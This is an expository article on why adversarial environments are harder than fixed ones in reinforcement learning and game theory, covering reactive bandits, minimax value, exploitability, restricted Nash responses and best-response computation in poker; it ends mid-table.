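# Exploitability and Nonstationarity: Why Adversarial Environments Are Formally Harder

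## Fixed, helpful and hostile environments

In reinforcement learning and game theory, an adversarial environment responds to how an agent acts in ways that lower the agent's reward. Its usual counterpart is a fixed environment, whose rules do not change over time or depend on the agent's behavior. Researchers in both fields commonly regard adversarial environments as harder to do well in. A good deal of mathematics supports this view, but the results support several separate claims that people tend to conflate.

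An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a poker program. The environment is everything else that affects the outcome. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number, and higher is better. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always shoot left" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin and shoot left on heads". Luck usually affects the rewards, so the natural way to compare policies is by expected reward, the average over many repetitions.

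A game of patience with a well-shuffled deck is a fixed environment, because the order of the cards doesn't depend on the player's habits. A café where the barista starts a regular's usual coffee when she walks in is a helpful environment, and it serves her better the more predictable she is. A penalty kick is a hostile environment, because a goalkeeper who has watched the striker shoot left all season will dive left.

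### Decision processes and games

The standard model of a single agent in a fixed environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state once the agent has acted in the present one, and a rule for the rewards. The agent can see the current state, and nothing earlier makes any difference to what comes next. Write π for the policy, r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the successive rewards, and γ for a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. From a given starting state, the policy's score is

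V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over all the chance events involved. Only π is up to the agent, and everything else in the calculation stays put. So each policy has one score, and in principle one could rank every policy in a single list. The top of that list is also fairly simple: as Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, point out, every MDP has an optimal policy that never randomizes. A patience player has no use for a coin.

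A Markov game is an MDP with two or more agents, whose joint actions determine the next state and each agent's reward. A two-agent game is zero-sum if one agent's gain always equals the other's loss, as in two-player poker with no house fee. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase are also in a Markov game, but they succeed or fail together. In both cases, the best an agent can achieve depends on the other agent's choices as well as its own, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains.

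The score therefore needs a second argument, V(π, σ), where σ is the other player's policy. If σ never changes, the other player can be treated as part of the environment. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that keep learning throughout their lives, shows that averaging the rewards and transition probabilities over the other players' fixed action probabilities leaves an ordinary MDP.

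But if the other player has studied the agent, σ is a function of π and the score is V(π, σ(π)). We then can't say how good the policy is until we specify how the environment responds to π. A high score against one σ may be very weak evidence of how the policy will do against another.

### A slot machine that reacts

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, define friendliness and hostility by this dependence. They observe that game theory has a clear notion of an adversary in zero-sum games but a less clear one outside them, and that "friendly" and "indifferent" have no standard meaning. Their definition ignores motives and depends on how the environment reacts to the agent's private strategy, meaning the probabilities from which the agent draws its action, beyond any reaction to the action itself. An indifferent environment does not react to these probabilities. A friendly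 one changes its behaviour in response to them to raise the agent's expected payoff, and a hostile one does so to lower it.

To make this exact, let x be the agent's action, z the environment's, and U(x, z) the agent's payoff. Each side has a default strategy Q and ends up playing some strategy P. The two are coupled through one quantity:

J = E[U(x, z)] − (1/α)·KL(P(x)‖Q(x)) − (1/β)·KL(P(z)‖Q(z))

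KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from Q and is zero when they are the same. J is the expected payoff minus a penalty on each side for departing from its default. The agent chooses its strategy to maximize J, and α sets how freely it can depart from its default.

The parameter β does the same for the environment, with a twist. If β is positive, the environment also maximizes J, which makes it a friend. If β is negative, its charge changes sign and the environment minimizes J, which makes it a foe. The size of β sets the strength of the reaction: near zero the environment can barely leave its default, while a large value, positive or negative, lets it go almost anywhere. Solving for the environment's best reply to a given policy yields

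P(z) = Q(z)·exp(β·U(z)) / N

where U(z) is what the agent can expect if the environment does z, and N scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In words: take the default probability of each move and multiply it by a factor that grows with the agent's benefit (for a friend) or shrinks with it (for a foe).

The worked example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. In every round, the machine puts a reward of 1 behind one arm and nothing behind the other, and the agent pulls an arm. By default, the reward is behind arm 1 with probability 0.4 and arm 2 with probability 0.6, written Q = (0.4, 0.6). Ortega and Legg compare four such machines, with β equal to 0, 1, −1 and −2. The agent plays 1,000 rounds, either tossing a fair coin each time to choose an arm or pulling arm 1 five hundred times and then arm 2 five hundred times. Each arm gets about half the pulls under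 both strategies.

A reward behind either arm is worth 0.5 to the coin-tossing agent, so the formula multiplies both default probabilities by the same factor, exp(0.5β), which then cancels. All four machines therefore stay at (0.4, 0.6), and the agent expects 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50 regardless of β. Because the agent favors neither arm, the machine has nothing in its policy to exploit or assist.

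Now the predictable order. While the agent is certain to pull arm 1, a reward there is worth 1 to it and a reward behind arm 2 is worth 0. Only the weight on arm 1 changes:

chance of a reward on arm 1 = 0.4·exp(β) / (0.4·exp(β) + 0.6)

With β = −2, exp(β) is about 0.135, so the chance is 0.054 / 0.654, or 0.083. In the second half the agent is certain to pull arm 2, and the same reasoning gives 0.6·exp(β) / (0.6·exp(β) + 0.4), which is 0.081 / 0.481, or 0.169. The average of the two halves is about 0.13. Here are all four machines:

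| Machine | β | Chance of reward, pulling arm 1 | Chance of reward, pulling arm 2 | Average, predictable order | Average, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Hostile | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| More hostile | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

(These are expected values from the formula. A simulated run of 1,000 rounds will scatter a little around them.)

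Predictability has no effect on the payoff from the indifferent machine, raises it by 0.22 a round on the friendly one, and lowers it by 0.37 on the most hostile one, although the sequence of pulls is the same on all three.

The coin is not free either. An agent that always pulled arm 2 would earn 0.60 from the indifferent machine and 0.80 from the friendly one, so tossing a coin everywhere means giving up 0.10 and 0.30 respectively in return for a safe 0.50. Even against the mildly hostile machine the fair coin is slightly too cautious: a coin weighted 60 to 40 towards arm 2 earns about 0.51, because a weak opponent cannot quite undo its own lean. That small surplus vanishes as β heads towards minus infinity. In the limit the predictable agent gets nothing at all, and only the fair coin still earns 0.50. (The gap between what a policy earns against its most damaging opponent and what the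 agent could have guaranteed is the policy's exploitability.)

Friendly environments can complicate the agent's choice too. Ortega and Legg also computed the best strategy for a highly rational agent facing four arms with bell-shaped payoff distributions, where the arm with the highest average was the least variable. When β was near zero, the agent mostly pulled that arm. In a hostile environment, it spread its pulls across arms. In a friendly one, it concentrated on a single arm again, but as β rose, it switched to more variable arms with lower averages. A more variable payoff takes less effort to push upwards, so a friendly enough environment can make an arm with a lower average the best choice.

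Real learning algorithms also face this problem. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, an agent enters a room and must guess which of two boxes holds a reward. A simulated friend places the reward in one room, a simulated foe places it in another, and the placement is random in a third. The friend and foe predict the agent's next choice from its past ones, giving recent choices more weight, without access to its policy. The agent should stick to one box with the friend and randomize with the foe.

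The researchers trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, separately in each room for a million steps. Both did well with the friend. Against the foe, A2C learned a randomized policy and came close to the best possible score. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and takes the highest, apart from a small share of random exploratory moves, so it has no direct way to choose a 50–50 mix. Instead, it learned to walk into the wall repeatedly until a random move carried it left or right. This worked reasonably well until the training schedule cut the random moves to 1 per cent, which made the policy almost deterministic, and it did poorly. These are two old algorithms in a toy world, but the difficulty is easy to recognize, since a method that looks for the single best action is poorly suited to a problem where the best policy is a random mix.

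Many training methods add a bonus for keeping a policy somewhat random. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) brings together results showing that this bonus is equivalent to hedging against an imaginary opponent who can change the rewards in a limited set of ways. An agent can therefore gain some protection without ever facing a real opponent, but the guarantee covers only those changes.

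### Change, reaction and hostility

Discussions of environments often conflate "nonstationary" with "adversarial". The two terms involve three properties, each of which can occur without the others.

The simplest case is an environment that changes over time. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a taxi driver who meets different traffic and demand in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening. The paper calls this kind of change "passive" because it does not depend on the agent, in this case on how the taxi drives. Even so, a learner that adjusts only to present conditions may lose what it knew about earlier ones. If the rules can change in any way at all, past experience carries no consistent signal and learning is impossible, even without an adversary.

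Reaction means that the outcome depends on the policy, which does not require the rules to change. The most hostile slot machine above always follows the same formula, so anyone who plays the same policy again next year will get the same expected score. The machine looks unstable only to a learner whose own policy is changing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that something similar happens in Markov games, where the game may stay fixed while the odds facing each player shift because the others are revising their policies.

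Ortega and Legg suggest a test for whether an environment is reacting to the agent. If knowing the agent's policy improves predictions of the environment's move even when the action is already known, then information about the policy is reaching the environment. For example, suppose the agent has just pulled arm 1. On the indifferent machine, the chance that the reward was there is 0.40, whether the agent chose the arm by coin toss or by plan. On the most hostile machine, it is 0.40 after a coin toss and 0.08 after a plan. The test needs an agent that varies its policy. Over repeated rounds, it also needs some assumption that the environment's rule is not drifting, since drift can make the evidence for reaction less clear.

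Environments often react to predictions or actions without being hostile. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies forecasts that alter what they forecast, such as traffic predictions that influence traffic. Drivers who avoid a predicted jam may make the prediction wrong without meaning the forecaster any harm. Bell and colleagues give a longer example with driverless cars. Suppose a car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers cannot tell which. Careful days bring fewer accidents for a modest loss of time, so the company makes all its cars careful. Everyone now knows that these cars give way, so people cut in front of them. Journeys get much longer, and part of the safety gain disappears. The trial correctly measured the effect of careful actions under a mixed policy, but the company deployed a careful policy.

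Bell and colleagues call such environments Newcomblike, after a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A version with small numbers shows how bad things can get with no enemy in sight. Let p be the probability with which the agent's policy chooses action 1. Action 1 pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Action 2 pays 5 more than that in either case. Under any given policy, then, action 2 looks better by 5. But the expected score of the policy as a whole works out at

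p·10p + (1 − p)·(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when the agent never takes action 2. Always choosing action 1 earns 10, and always choosing action 2 earns 5. An agent that learns a value for each action, and ends up always taking the one it values most, can only settle on action 2 if its estimates are accurate in the long run. Bell and colleagues prove this as a case of a general theorem. The learner gets half of what is on offer, and the cause is reaction alone.

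An environment can also be hostile without reacting. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player is desperate to win but chooses moves with the same probabilities every time. Although the game is zero-sum, the opponent faces a fixed environment, which counts as indifferent under Ortega and Legg's definition. That is an odd use of the word, but a sensible one for choosing a policy. A more serious limitation is that β doesn't separate will from ability. A half-hearted enemy and an incompetent one can have the same β, even though the incompetent one may improve.

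### Four senses of "harder"

The claim that hostile environments are harder can mean four things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest.

The claim that adversarial environments are harder can be about the *objective*. In a fixed environment the aim is a high average score, while against an opponent who adapts it is usually a good score even against the most damaging reply. These aims lead to different policies, as in the examples of the coin and the second arm above. But a different objective isn't necessarily harder to meet, since few policies are easier to carry out than tossing a coin.

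The claim that adversarial environments are harder can be about *learning* or *computation*. The learning claim is about how much experience an agent needs before it does well, and whether any amount is enough. Whether the opponent's moves depend on what the learner has done matters a great deal here. The computation claim is about how much calculation it takes to find a good policy when the agent already has the complete rules and nothing is left to learn.

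Finally, it can be a claim about *training dynamics*, meaning whether step-by-step improvement ever settles on a policy. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death can predict the man's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as he does. If survival is worth 10 and the man stays with probability p, his expected score is 20p(1 − p), which peaks at 5 when he tosses a fair coin and falls to zero if he commits to either city. The coin toss is also the only policy on which a value-learning agent could settle. But an agent that nearly always takes the action that currently looks best, and occasionally explores, never plays an even mix, so its policy never settles.

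## Minimax value and exploitability

An agent whose opponent has studied it has no single score until we say how the opponent responds. In zero-sum games, game theorists usually assume the most damaging response. Let x be the agent's policy, y the opponent's, and u(x, y) the agent's expected payoff, which is also the opponent's expected loss. The minimax value of the game is

v = max over x of min over y of u(x, y)

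Each policy x has a worst-case payoff, which is the agent's expected payoff against the opponent's most damaging reply. The minimax value v is the highest worst-case payoff over all policies. An agent that plays a policy with this worst-case payoff can expect at least v against any opponent.

### Who moves first

In the formula, the agent commits to a policy first, and the opponent replies. In some games, this order matters a great deal.

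In matching pennies, each player lays down a coin. The agent wins 1 if the coins show the same face and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose each player must simply pick a face, and one of them sees the other's pick. If the agent goes first, the opponent lays down the other face and the agent loses 1. If the opponent goes first, the agent copies the face and wins 1. The whole difference of 2 comes from going second. (Going second never hurts in a zero-sum game, since a player who sees the other's choice can always ignore it.)

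Now let the agent show heads with probability p. Its expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. These are negatives of each other, so the worse one is below 0 unless p = 1/2, when both are 0. The opponent can likewise hold the agent to 0 by tossing a fair coin. The value of the game is therefore 0, and it no longer matters who commits first. Even if the agent announced its policy, the opponent would learn only that both faces are equally likely. This assumes the opponent can't see the result of the agent's toss before choosing, because an opponent who could would still win every time.

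John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same thing happens in every two-player zero-sum game where each side has finitely many deterministic policies. Once both players can randomize,

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

The value need not be zero, and the best mix need not be even. Here is a lopsided game, with the agent's payoffs:

| | Opponent picks left | Opponent picks right |
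|---|---|---|
| Agent picks top | +3 | −2 |
| Agent picks bottom | −1 | 0 |

Without randomizing, the agent's safest choice is bottom, which guarantees −1, and the opponent's safest choice is right, which limits the agent to at most 0. There is a gap between these two guarantees. If the agent picks top with probability p, it expects 4p − 1 against left and −2p against right. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the agent's worst case is best when they are equal, at p = 1/6, where it expects −1/3 against either choice. The opponent can hold the agent to −1/3 by picking left with probability 1/3. Randomizing removes the advantage of moving second, but the game still slightly favors the opponent.

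Von Neumann's theorem needs two players, opposed payoffs and private randomization, and it can fail when there are infinitely many possible moves. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published an example in 1957. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The opponent wins 1 if its number is higher than the agent's by less than a half. The round is a draw if the numbers are equal or the opponent's is higher by exactly a half, and otherwise the agent wins 1. If the agent has to reveal its probabilities first, it can guarantee no more than 1/3 on average. If the opponent has to reveal first, the agent can get 3/7. Going second therefore gains a player about 0.095 a round, even when both players randomize as well as they can. This gap comes from the abrupt jumps in payoff around the draws, and if all the draws count as wins for the same player, the game has a value. Poker, chess and Go are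 finite as people play them in competition, so the theorem covers their two-player versions.

### Exploitability

In symbols, a policy's exploitability is the value of the game minus the policy's payoff against a best response:

e(x) = v − min over y of u(x, y)

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero for a policy that guarantees the minimax value. In matching pennies, an agent that shows heads 60 per cent of the time has an exploitability of 0.2, because an opponent who always shows tails wins an average of 0.2 a round. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, call a policy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε.

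The best response never needs to be random, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) note in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. A randomized reply does as much damage as the average of the deterministic replies it mixes, so at least one of those does at least as much damage on its own. We can therefore measure exploitability in a small game by checking every deterministic reply. A game the size of poker has far too many to check, and finding the best response becomes a research problem.

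In a two-player zero-sum game, two policies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when both have zero exploitability. Such a game may have several equilibria, but they are interchangeable, meaning that one player's policy from any equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the other player's policy from any other. An agent can therefore compute an equilibrium by itself, play its own policy from it, and be sure of at least the game's value without knowing which policy the opponent will play.

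None of this carries over to three or more players. Researchers still speak of exploitability there, but they mean the average gain from deviating. For each player, work out how much that player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else stays put, and average over the players:

e(π) = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ max over πᵢ′ of vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − vᵢ(π) ]

Here π is the full set of policies, N is the number of players, vᵢ is player i's expected payoff, and π₋ᵢ is the policies of everyone except i. In a two-player zero-sum game, the score is the average of the two players' exploitabilities. With more players, a score of zero still means that no player can gain by deviating alone, but it no longer guarantees that a player's payoff won't fall if the others change their policies.

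Suppose three people each lay down a coin. If one coin doesn't match the other two, its owner pays 1 to each of the other players. If all three always show heads, nobody pays anything, and anyone who switches to tails alone loses 2. So "everyone shows heads" is a Nash equilibrium with an exploitability of zero. But if two of the players agree to switch to tails, the third loses 2 a round without changing policy. A newcomer who always shows heads also loses 2 a round when the other two always show tails, even though "everyone shows tails" is an equilibrium too. The highest expected payoff a player can guarantee against the other two acting together is −1, which they get by tossing the coin.

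Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, applied this multi-player measure to SearchBot, their program for the seven-player board game Diplomacy. In 116 anonymous games on a website, SearchBot averaged 26.6 per cent of the available score, compared with 14.3 per cent for an average player. They point out that this average does not account for how people might adapt if the bot's style became common. They therefore trained a second program to beat six copies of a faster but weaker imitation of SearchBot, because SearchBot itself was too slow to train against. This exploiter scored at least 42 per cent, leaving less than 10 per cent for each of the six copies.

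SearchBot is almost certainly harder to exploit than its imitation. Two of the world's leading Diplomacy players played 35 games between them against six copies of SearchBot and averaged a score of only 5.7 per cent. Their failure to find a weakness doesn't mean there is none, because a search for exploits can only establish a lower bound on exploitability.

### A high average does not bound the worst case

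The Diplomacy figures are an example of something more general, which is easy to prove. Let payoffs run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and suppose we test the agent against opponents drawn from some population. One opponent policy, y*, has probability 0.001 in that population. The agent always loses to y* and beats everybody else, so its average is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1) = 0.998

An opponent who adapts plays y* every time, so the agent always gets −1. If y* has probability ε in the population instead of 0.001, the agent's average payoff is 1 − 2ε, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks, while its worst case stays at −1. If y* is absent from the population, the average is exactly 1 and the worst case is still −1.

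Setting a bicycle lock is a game of this kind. The owner sets a three-digit code and a thief gets one guess. The owner scores 1 if the lock holds and −1 if it opens. If thieves guess uniformly at random from the 1,000 codes, an owner who always uses 417 averages 0.998, and so does an owner who draws a new code at random every day. But a thief who has watched the first owner can open the lock every time, while watching the second owner doesn't help. The value of the game is 0.998, so the first policy has an exploitability of 1.998 and the second has an exploitability of 0. Even a long test against random thieves might not reveal the first policy's weakness, since there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 of them in a row will all fail to guess 417.

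An agent's average payoff over a population gives some evidence about how it does against particular opponents. If an opponent has probability q in the population, the agent's payoff against that opponent must be at least 1 − (1 − average)/q. With an average of 0.998, this bound is 0.996 for an opponent who makes up half the population, which is a strong guarantee. For an opponent with probability 0.001, the bound is −1, which is already the lowest possible payoff. A good average is therefore strong evidence about common opponents but very weak evidence about rare ones, and an opponent who adapts can choose to be a rare one. Low exploitability, however, does guarantee a good average relative to the minimax value v, because a policy with exploitability e averages at least v − e against any population.

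Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off between exploiting opponents and being exploitable. Suppose half the population plays Rock, a quarter plays Paper and a quarter plays Scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Paper beats the half who play Rock and loses to the quarter who play Scissors, so always playing Paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. An opponent who notices will switch to Scissors and win every round. Playing each move with probability 1/3 averages 0 against any opponent.

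| Policy | Average against this population | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always Paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with weight p, otherwise uniform | +0.25p | −p |

The last row covers the strategies in between. With p = 0.1, the agent gains 0.025 a round on average and risks a loss of 0.1. The possible loss is always four times the average gain, so the choice depends on how likely the opponent is to adapt. If that probability is a, always playing Paper has an expected value of 0.25(1 − a) − a, which is positive only if a is below 0.2.

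### When a random policy helps

The policy with the best average in that table is deterministic, and this is no accident. A mixed policy's average against a fixed population is just the weighted average of what its moves earn separately, so it can't be higher than what the best of those moves earns. An agent that only wants a high average can always put all its weight on one such move. (The same reasoning lies behind the fact that every MDP has an optimal policy that never randomizes.)

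The worst case of a mixed strategy can be much better than the worst case of any pure strategy in it. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, each move has a worst-case payoff of −1, but a different move beats each one. If a player chooses all three with equal probability, every reply wins as often as it loses, so the player's expected payoff is 0 whatever the opponent does.

In chess and Go, players take turns and can see the whole board, and such games always have a deterministic policy with zero exploitability. Nobody has found one for either game, and an opponent who finds a winning line against an exploitable deterministic policy can repeat it to win every time.

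In *Automatically Reinforcing a Game AI*, St-Pierre, Hoock and colleagues (2016) experimented with GnuGo, a Go program that makes some of its choices at random. Fixing the seed of its random number generator makes the program deterministic, so they used 32 seeds to make 32 deterministic versions. They played every version as Black against every version as White on a small board, for a total of 1,024 games, and built two players from the table of results. BestArm always uses the seed with the most wins. The Nash-portfolio treats the table as a zero-sum game, finds the minimax mix of seeds, and draws a seed from it before each game.

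BestArm and the Nash-portfolio did about equally well in single games. But against an opponent who repeated games and learned from them, BestArm did poorly and the Nash-portfolio did much better. The Nash-portfolio's formal guarantee covers only the opponents in the table, so a quite different program might still beat it badly.

### Is minimax too pessimistic?

Minimax value and exploitability both assume an opponent who can find the best response, and most opponents can't. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform random play earns 0 on average even against someone who always plays Rock. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, call equilibrium play overly conservative against weak opponents, and observe that programs that approximate it tend to beat such opponents only slightly. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent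 Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, objects that equilibrium play ignores what the agent has seen of its opponent, though he also thinks existing methods of modeling opponents have had quite limited success in games with hidden information. Davis (2015) makes a related criticism of exploitability, arguing that it leaves out how likely the worst case is, and points to extensive evidence that it can be a poor guide to how programs do against one another.

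The objection seems right that an agent has no reason to play minimax if it is sure its opponent will never adapt. But it is hard to be sure, and Johanson and colleagues measured what happens to an agent that is sure and wrong. They used two-player limit Texas hold'em and counted winnings in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller of the two bet sizes. A player who folds every hand loses 750. One test opponent, A60, was a failed experiment from an earlier project. A program that approximated equilibrium play beat A60 by only 93. A program that played a best response to a model of A60 beat it by 2,170, but lost to all seven of the other programs in the test, by between 305 and 701.

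Their remedy is the restricted Nash response. The agent has a model of the opponent and a degree of trust in it, q. It finds its policy by solving a modified game for an equilibrium. In each hand of this game, the opponent must follow the model with probability q and can otherwise play however it likes. The agent can't see which case applies, so it needs one policy that does well in both. At q = 0 this is ordinary equilibrium play, and at q = 1 it is a best response to the model.

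What makes the method attractive is that it wastes nothing. Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any q above zero, no policy with the same exploitability or less does better against the model. The proof is short. Write m for the model. In the altered game, a policy x earns

q·u(x, m) + (1 − q)·(v − e(x))

because a free opponent plays the best response. The restricted Nash response makes this sum as large as possible. A rival policy that was no more exploitable would do at least as well on the second term, so if it also did better on the first, its sum would be larger, which is impossible.

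We can solve the altered game by hand for rock-paper-scissors, with the population above as the model. The solution is uniform play when q is below 2/3 and always Paper when q is above 8/9. Between those values, it is to play Rock a third of the time and Paper two thirds of the time. That policy averages +0.167 against the population and has a worst case of −0.333. Blending Paper into uniform play with p = 1/3 has the same worst case but averages only +0.083. The blend breaks even against an opponent who switches to Paper, but an agent that already accepts a loss of 0.333 against Scissors doesn't need that protection. Milec and colleagues likewise report that restricted Nash responses do significantly better than mixing an equilibrium with a best response.

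In the poker experiment, Johanson and colleagues chose q so that exploitability came to about 100 millibets per hand, measured in a simplified version of the game that their computers could handle. The three ways of dealing with A60 compare as follows:

| Policy | Against A60 | Average over eight opponents | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | +2,170 | −142 | −701 |
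| Restricted Nash response to the same model | +582 | +78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium play | +93 | +56 | 0 |

The restricted Nash response gives up nearly three quarters of the winnings from A60 but almost stops losing to the other programs. Its average of +78 slightly overstates its general performance, because most of that comes from A60. Against the other seven programs it averages about +7, while near-equilibrium play averages about +51. Near-equilibrium play is therefore still the better choice for an agent that is unlikely to face A60.

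Johanson and colleagues ran a more telling test against two programs that had not been used to build any of the models. They gave an adaptive player four restricted Nash responses, each aimed at a different opponent, and let it switch between them according to results. It won more from the two new programs than near-equilibrium play did, while a player that switched between four plain best responses did badly against them. So a robust response can exploit weaknesses that are common among imperfect players, although two programs is a small sample.

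### Exploiting an opponent without risk

A restricted Nash response still exposes the agent to some loss from the first hand. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) look for a way to exploit an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing an expected payoff of at least the game's value over the match, whatever the opponent does. Jeary and Turrini recount that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible. They then disproved their conjecture and gave algorithms that achieve this whenever the opponent makes a certain kind of mistake.

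They call such a mistake a gift. The opponent gives one when the agent has an equilibrium policy to which the opponent's policy isn't a best response. The agent can then expect more than the value by playing that equilibrium policy. The agent keeps a running total of these surpluses. In the simplest version, it plays an equilibrium until the total is at least as large as the most it could lose by switching to a best response to its model of the opponent, and then it switches.

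Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts because the only equilibrium policy, uniform play, earns 0 against everything. Even an opponent who always plays Rock gives nothing away, so the agent can't exploit them without taking a risk. If the rules also let a player forfeit a round and lose 1, an opponent who forfeits against uniform play gives the agent a gift of 1. The agent can then play Paper for one round, or lean towards Paper with p = 0.1 for ten rounds, and its expected total for the match can't fall below zero. If the opponent keeps playing Rock, the agent's expected winnings from those rounds add to the amount it can risk next.

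The account must record expected winnings rather than actual winnings, which depend on luck. A uniform player who happens to beat Rock three times in a row has gained nothing in expectation. If it treated those three points as available to risk, it would take risks after good luck with nothing to offset them after bad luck, and its average winnings over many matches could fall below the value of the game.

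This bookkeeping also protects against an opponent who only pretends to be weak. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, warn that methods for exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to such deception, as well as to honest errors in the opponent model. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can play Rock for fifty rounds against a uniform player at no expected loss, wait for the agent to start playing Paper, and then switch to Scissors. An agent that waits for gifts before exploiting keeps playing uniformly, because this game offers none. In games that do have gifts, the opponent must first lose expected value to the agent before the deception can work.

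The original algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium, which can't feasibly be computed for the larger forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game, v, with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting policy. If that policy has an exploitability of 0.05, the agent is guaranteed v − 0.05, and anything it expects to win above that level counts as a gift. Ge and colleagues similarly argue that the usual standard of safety is too strict, because the policies people can compute for large games are exploitable anyway.

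## Best responses to a fixed policy, and what they showed in poker

Measuring how exploitable a policy is requires finding a best response to it, which is usually much easier than finding a good policy. The defender, who commits to a policy x, needs it to hold up against every possible opposing policy y, while the attacker needs only one y that does well against this particular x. If x is frozen, meaning that its probabilities never change, the attacker, unlike the defender, doesn't face an opponent who adapts. The attacker is then a single agent in a fixed environment and can use any method that works there.

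A fixed policy need not be computed in full before play starts. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a poker program that works out each decision during the hand. Its policy is still fixed because the calculation always gives the same probabilities in the same situation.

### From a game to a decision process

Chess is the easy case. The state is the board position on the attacker's turn, and the actions are the attacker's legal moves. After each move, the defender replies according to its frozen probabilities, and the resulting position is the next state. The reward is the result of the game. If the defender's reply depends only on the current board, nothing earlier affects what comes next, so this is an MDP with the defender as part of its rules.

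In poker the attacker can't see the opponent's cards, so it doesn't know the true state of the game. The remedy is to define the state as everything the attacker has seen: its own cards, the cards face up on the table and the betting so far. For this to be an MDP, these facts must be enough to fix the probability of whatever happens next, and they are. Write w(h) for the probability that the opponent holds hand h, and σ(a|h) for the probability that the frozen policy takes action a with that hand in the present situation. When the opponent takes action a, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

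new w(h) = w(h)·σ(a|h) / (sum of w(k)·σ(a|k) over all hands k)

The chance that the opponent takes a given later action is the average of the probability σ assigns to that action over the hands the opponent may hold, weighted by w. The attacker can calculate all this because σ is fixed. If the opponent were revising its policy, the same bet could later indicate different hands.

Kuhn poker, a game with three cards (jack, queen and king), shows the calculation in miniature. Each player puts in 1 and gets one card. Suppose the attacker holds the queen and the opponent bets 1 more. The opponent's frozen policy always bets with the king and bets with the jack with probability b, as a bluff. The two cards were equally likely before the bet, so the chance of a jack is now b/(1 + b). Compared with folding, calling gains 3 against a jack and loses 1 against a king, which comes to

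(3b − 1)/(1 + b)

If b is 1/2, calling is worth 1/3 more than folding, so the attacker should always call. If b is 1/5, calling is worth 1/3 less, so the attacker should always fold. The attacker can work this out in one line of arithmetic, but the defender has to find b = 1/3, the only value at which calling and folding are worth the same, without knowing who the opponent will be. In a longer game, the attacker repeats this calculation at every decision, working backwards from the end of the hand.

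The attacker still has to learn σ. If it has a copy of the defender's program, it can check what the program would do with each possible hand. Otherwise, it must play many games and learn by trial and error. If the defender changes policy in response to its losses during those games, the environment is no longer fixed.

### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. In limit hold'em it equals the smaller bet size, so an mbb is the same as a millibet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable margin.

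In two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, the reduction above is simple in principle but requires an enormous amount of computation. The game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, and examining them at three billion a second would take ten years. Nobody had measured the exploitability of a serious entry in the annual computer poker competition until *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a faster method.

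Their algorithm is faster mainly because the opponent can't see the attacker's cards, so the probability that the opponent bets a certain way with a given hand is the same whichever cards the attacker holds. Instead of repeating the calculation for each of the attacker's hands, the algorithm goes through the public events (the bets and the face-up cards) once, keeping a list of values, one for each of up to 1,326 hands. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster. They also sorted hands by strength to speed up the final comparison, treated interchangeable suits as one case, and split the work into 24,570 independent pieces. The whole job took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

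They then ran it on programs from the 2010 competition, including Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the main event:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb) | Exploitability (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
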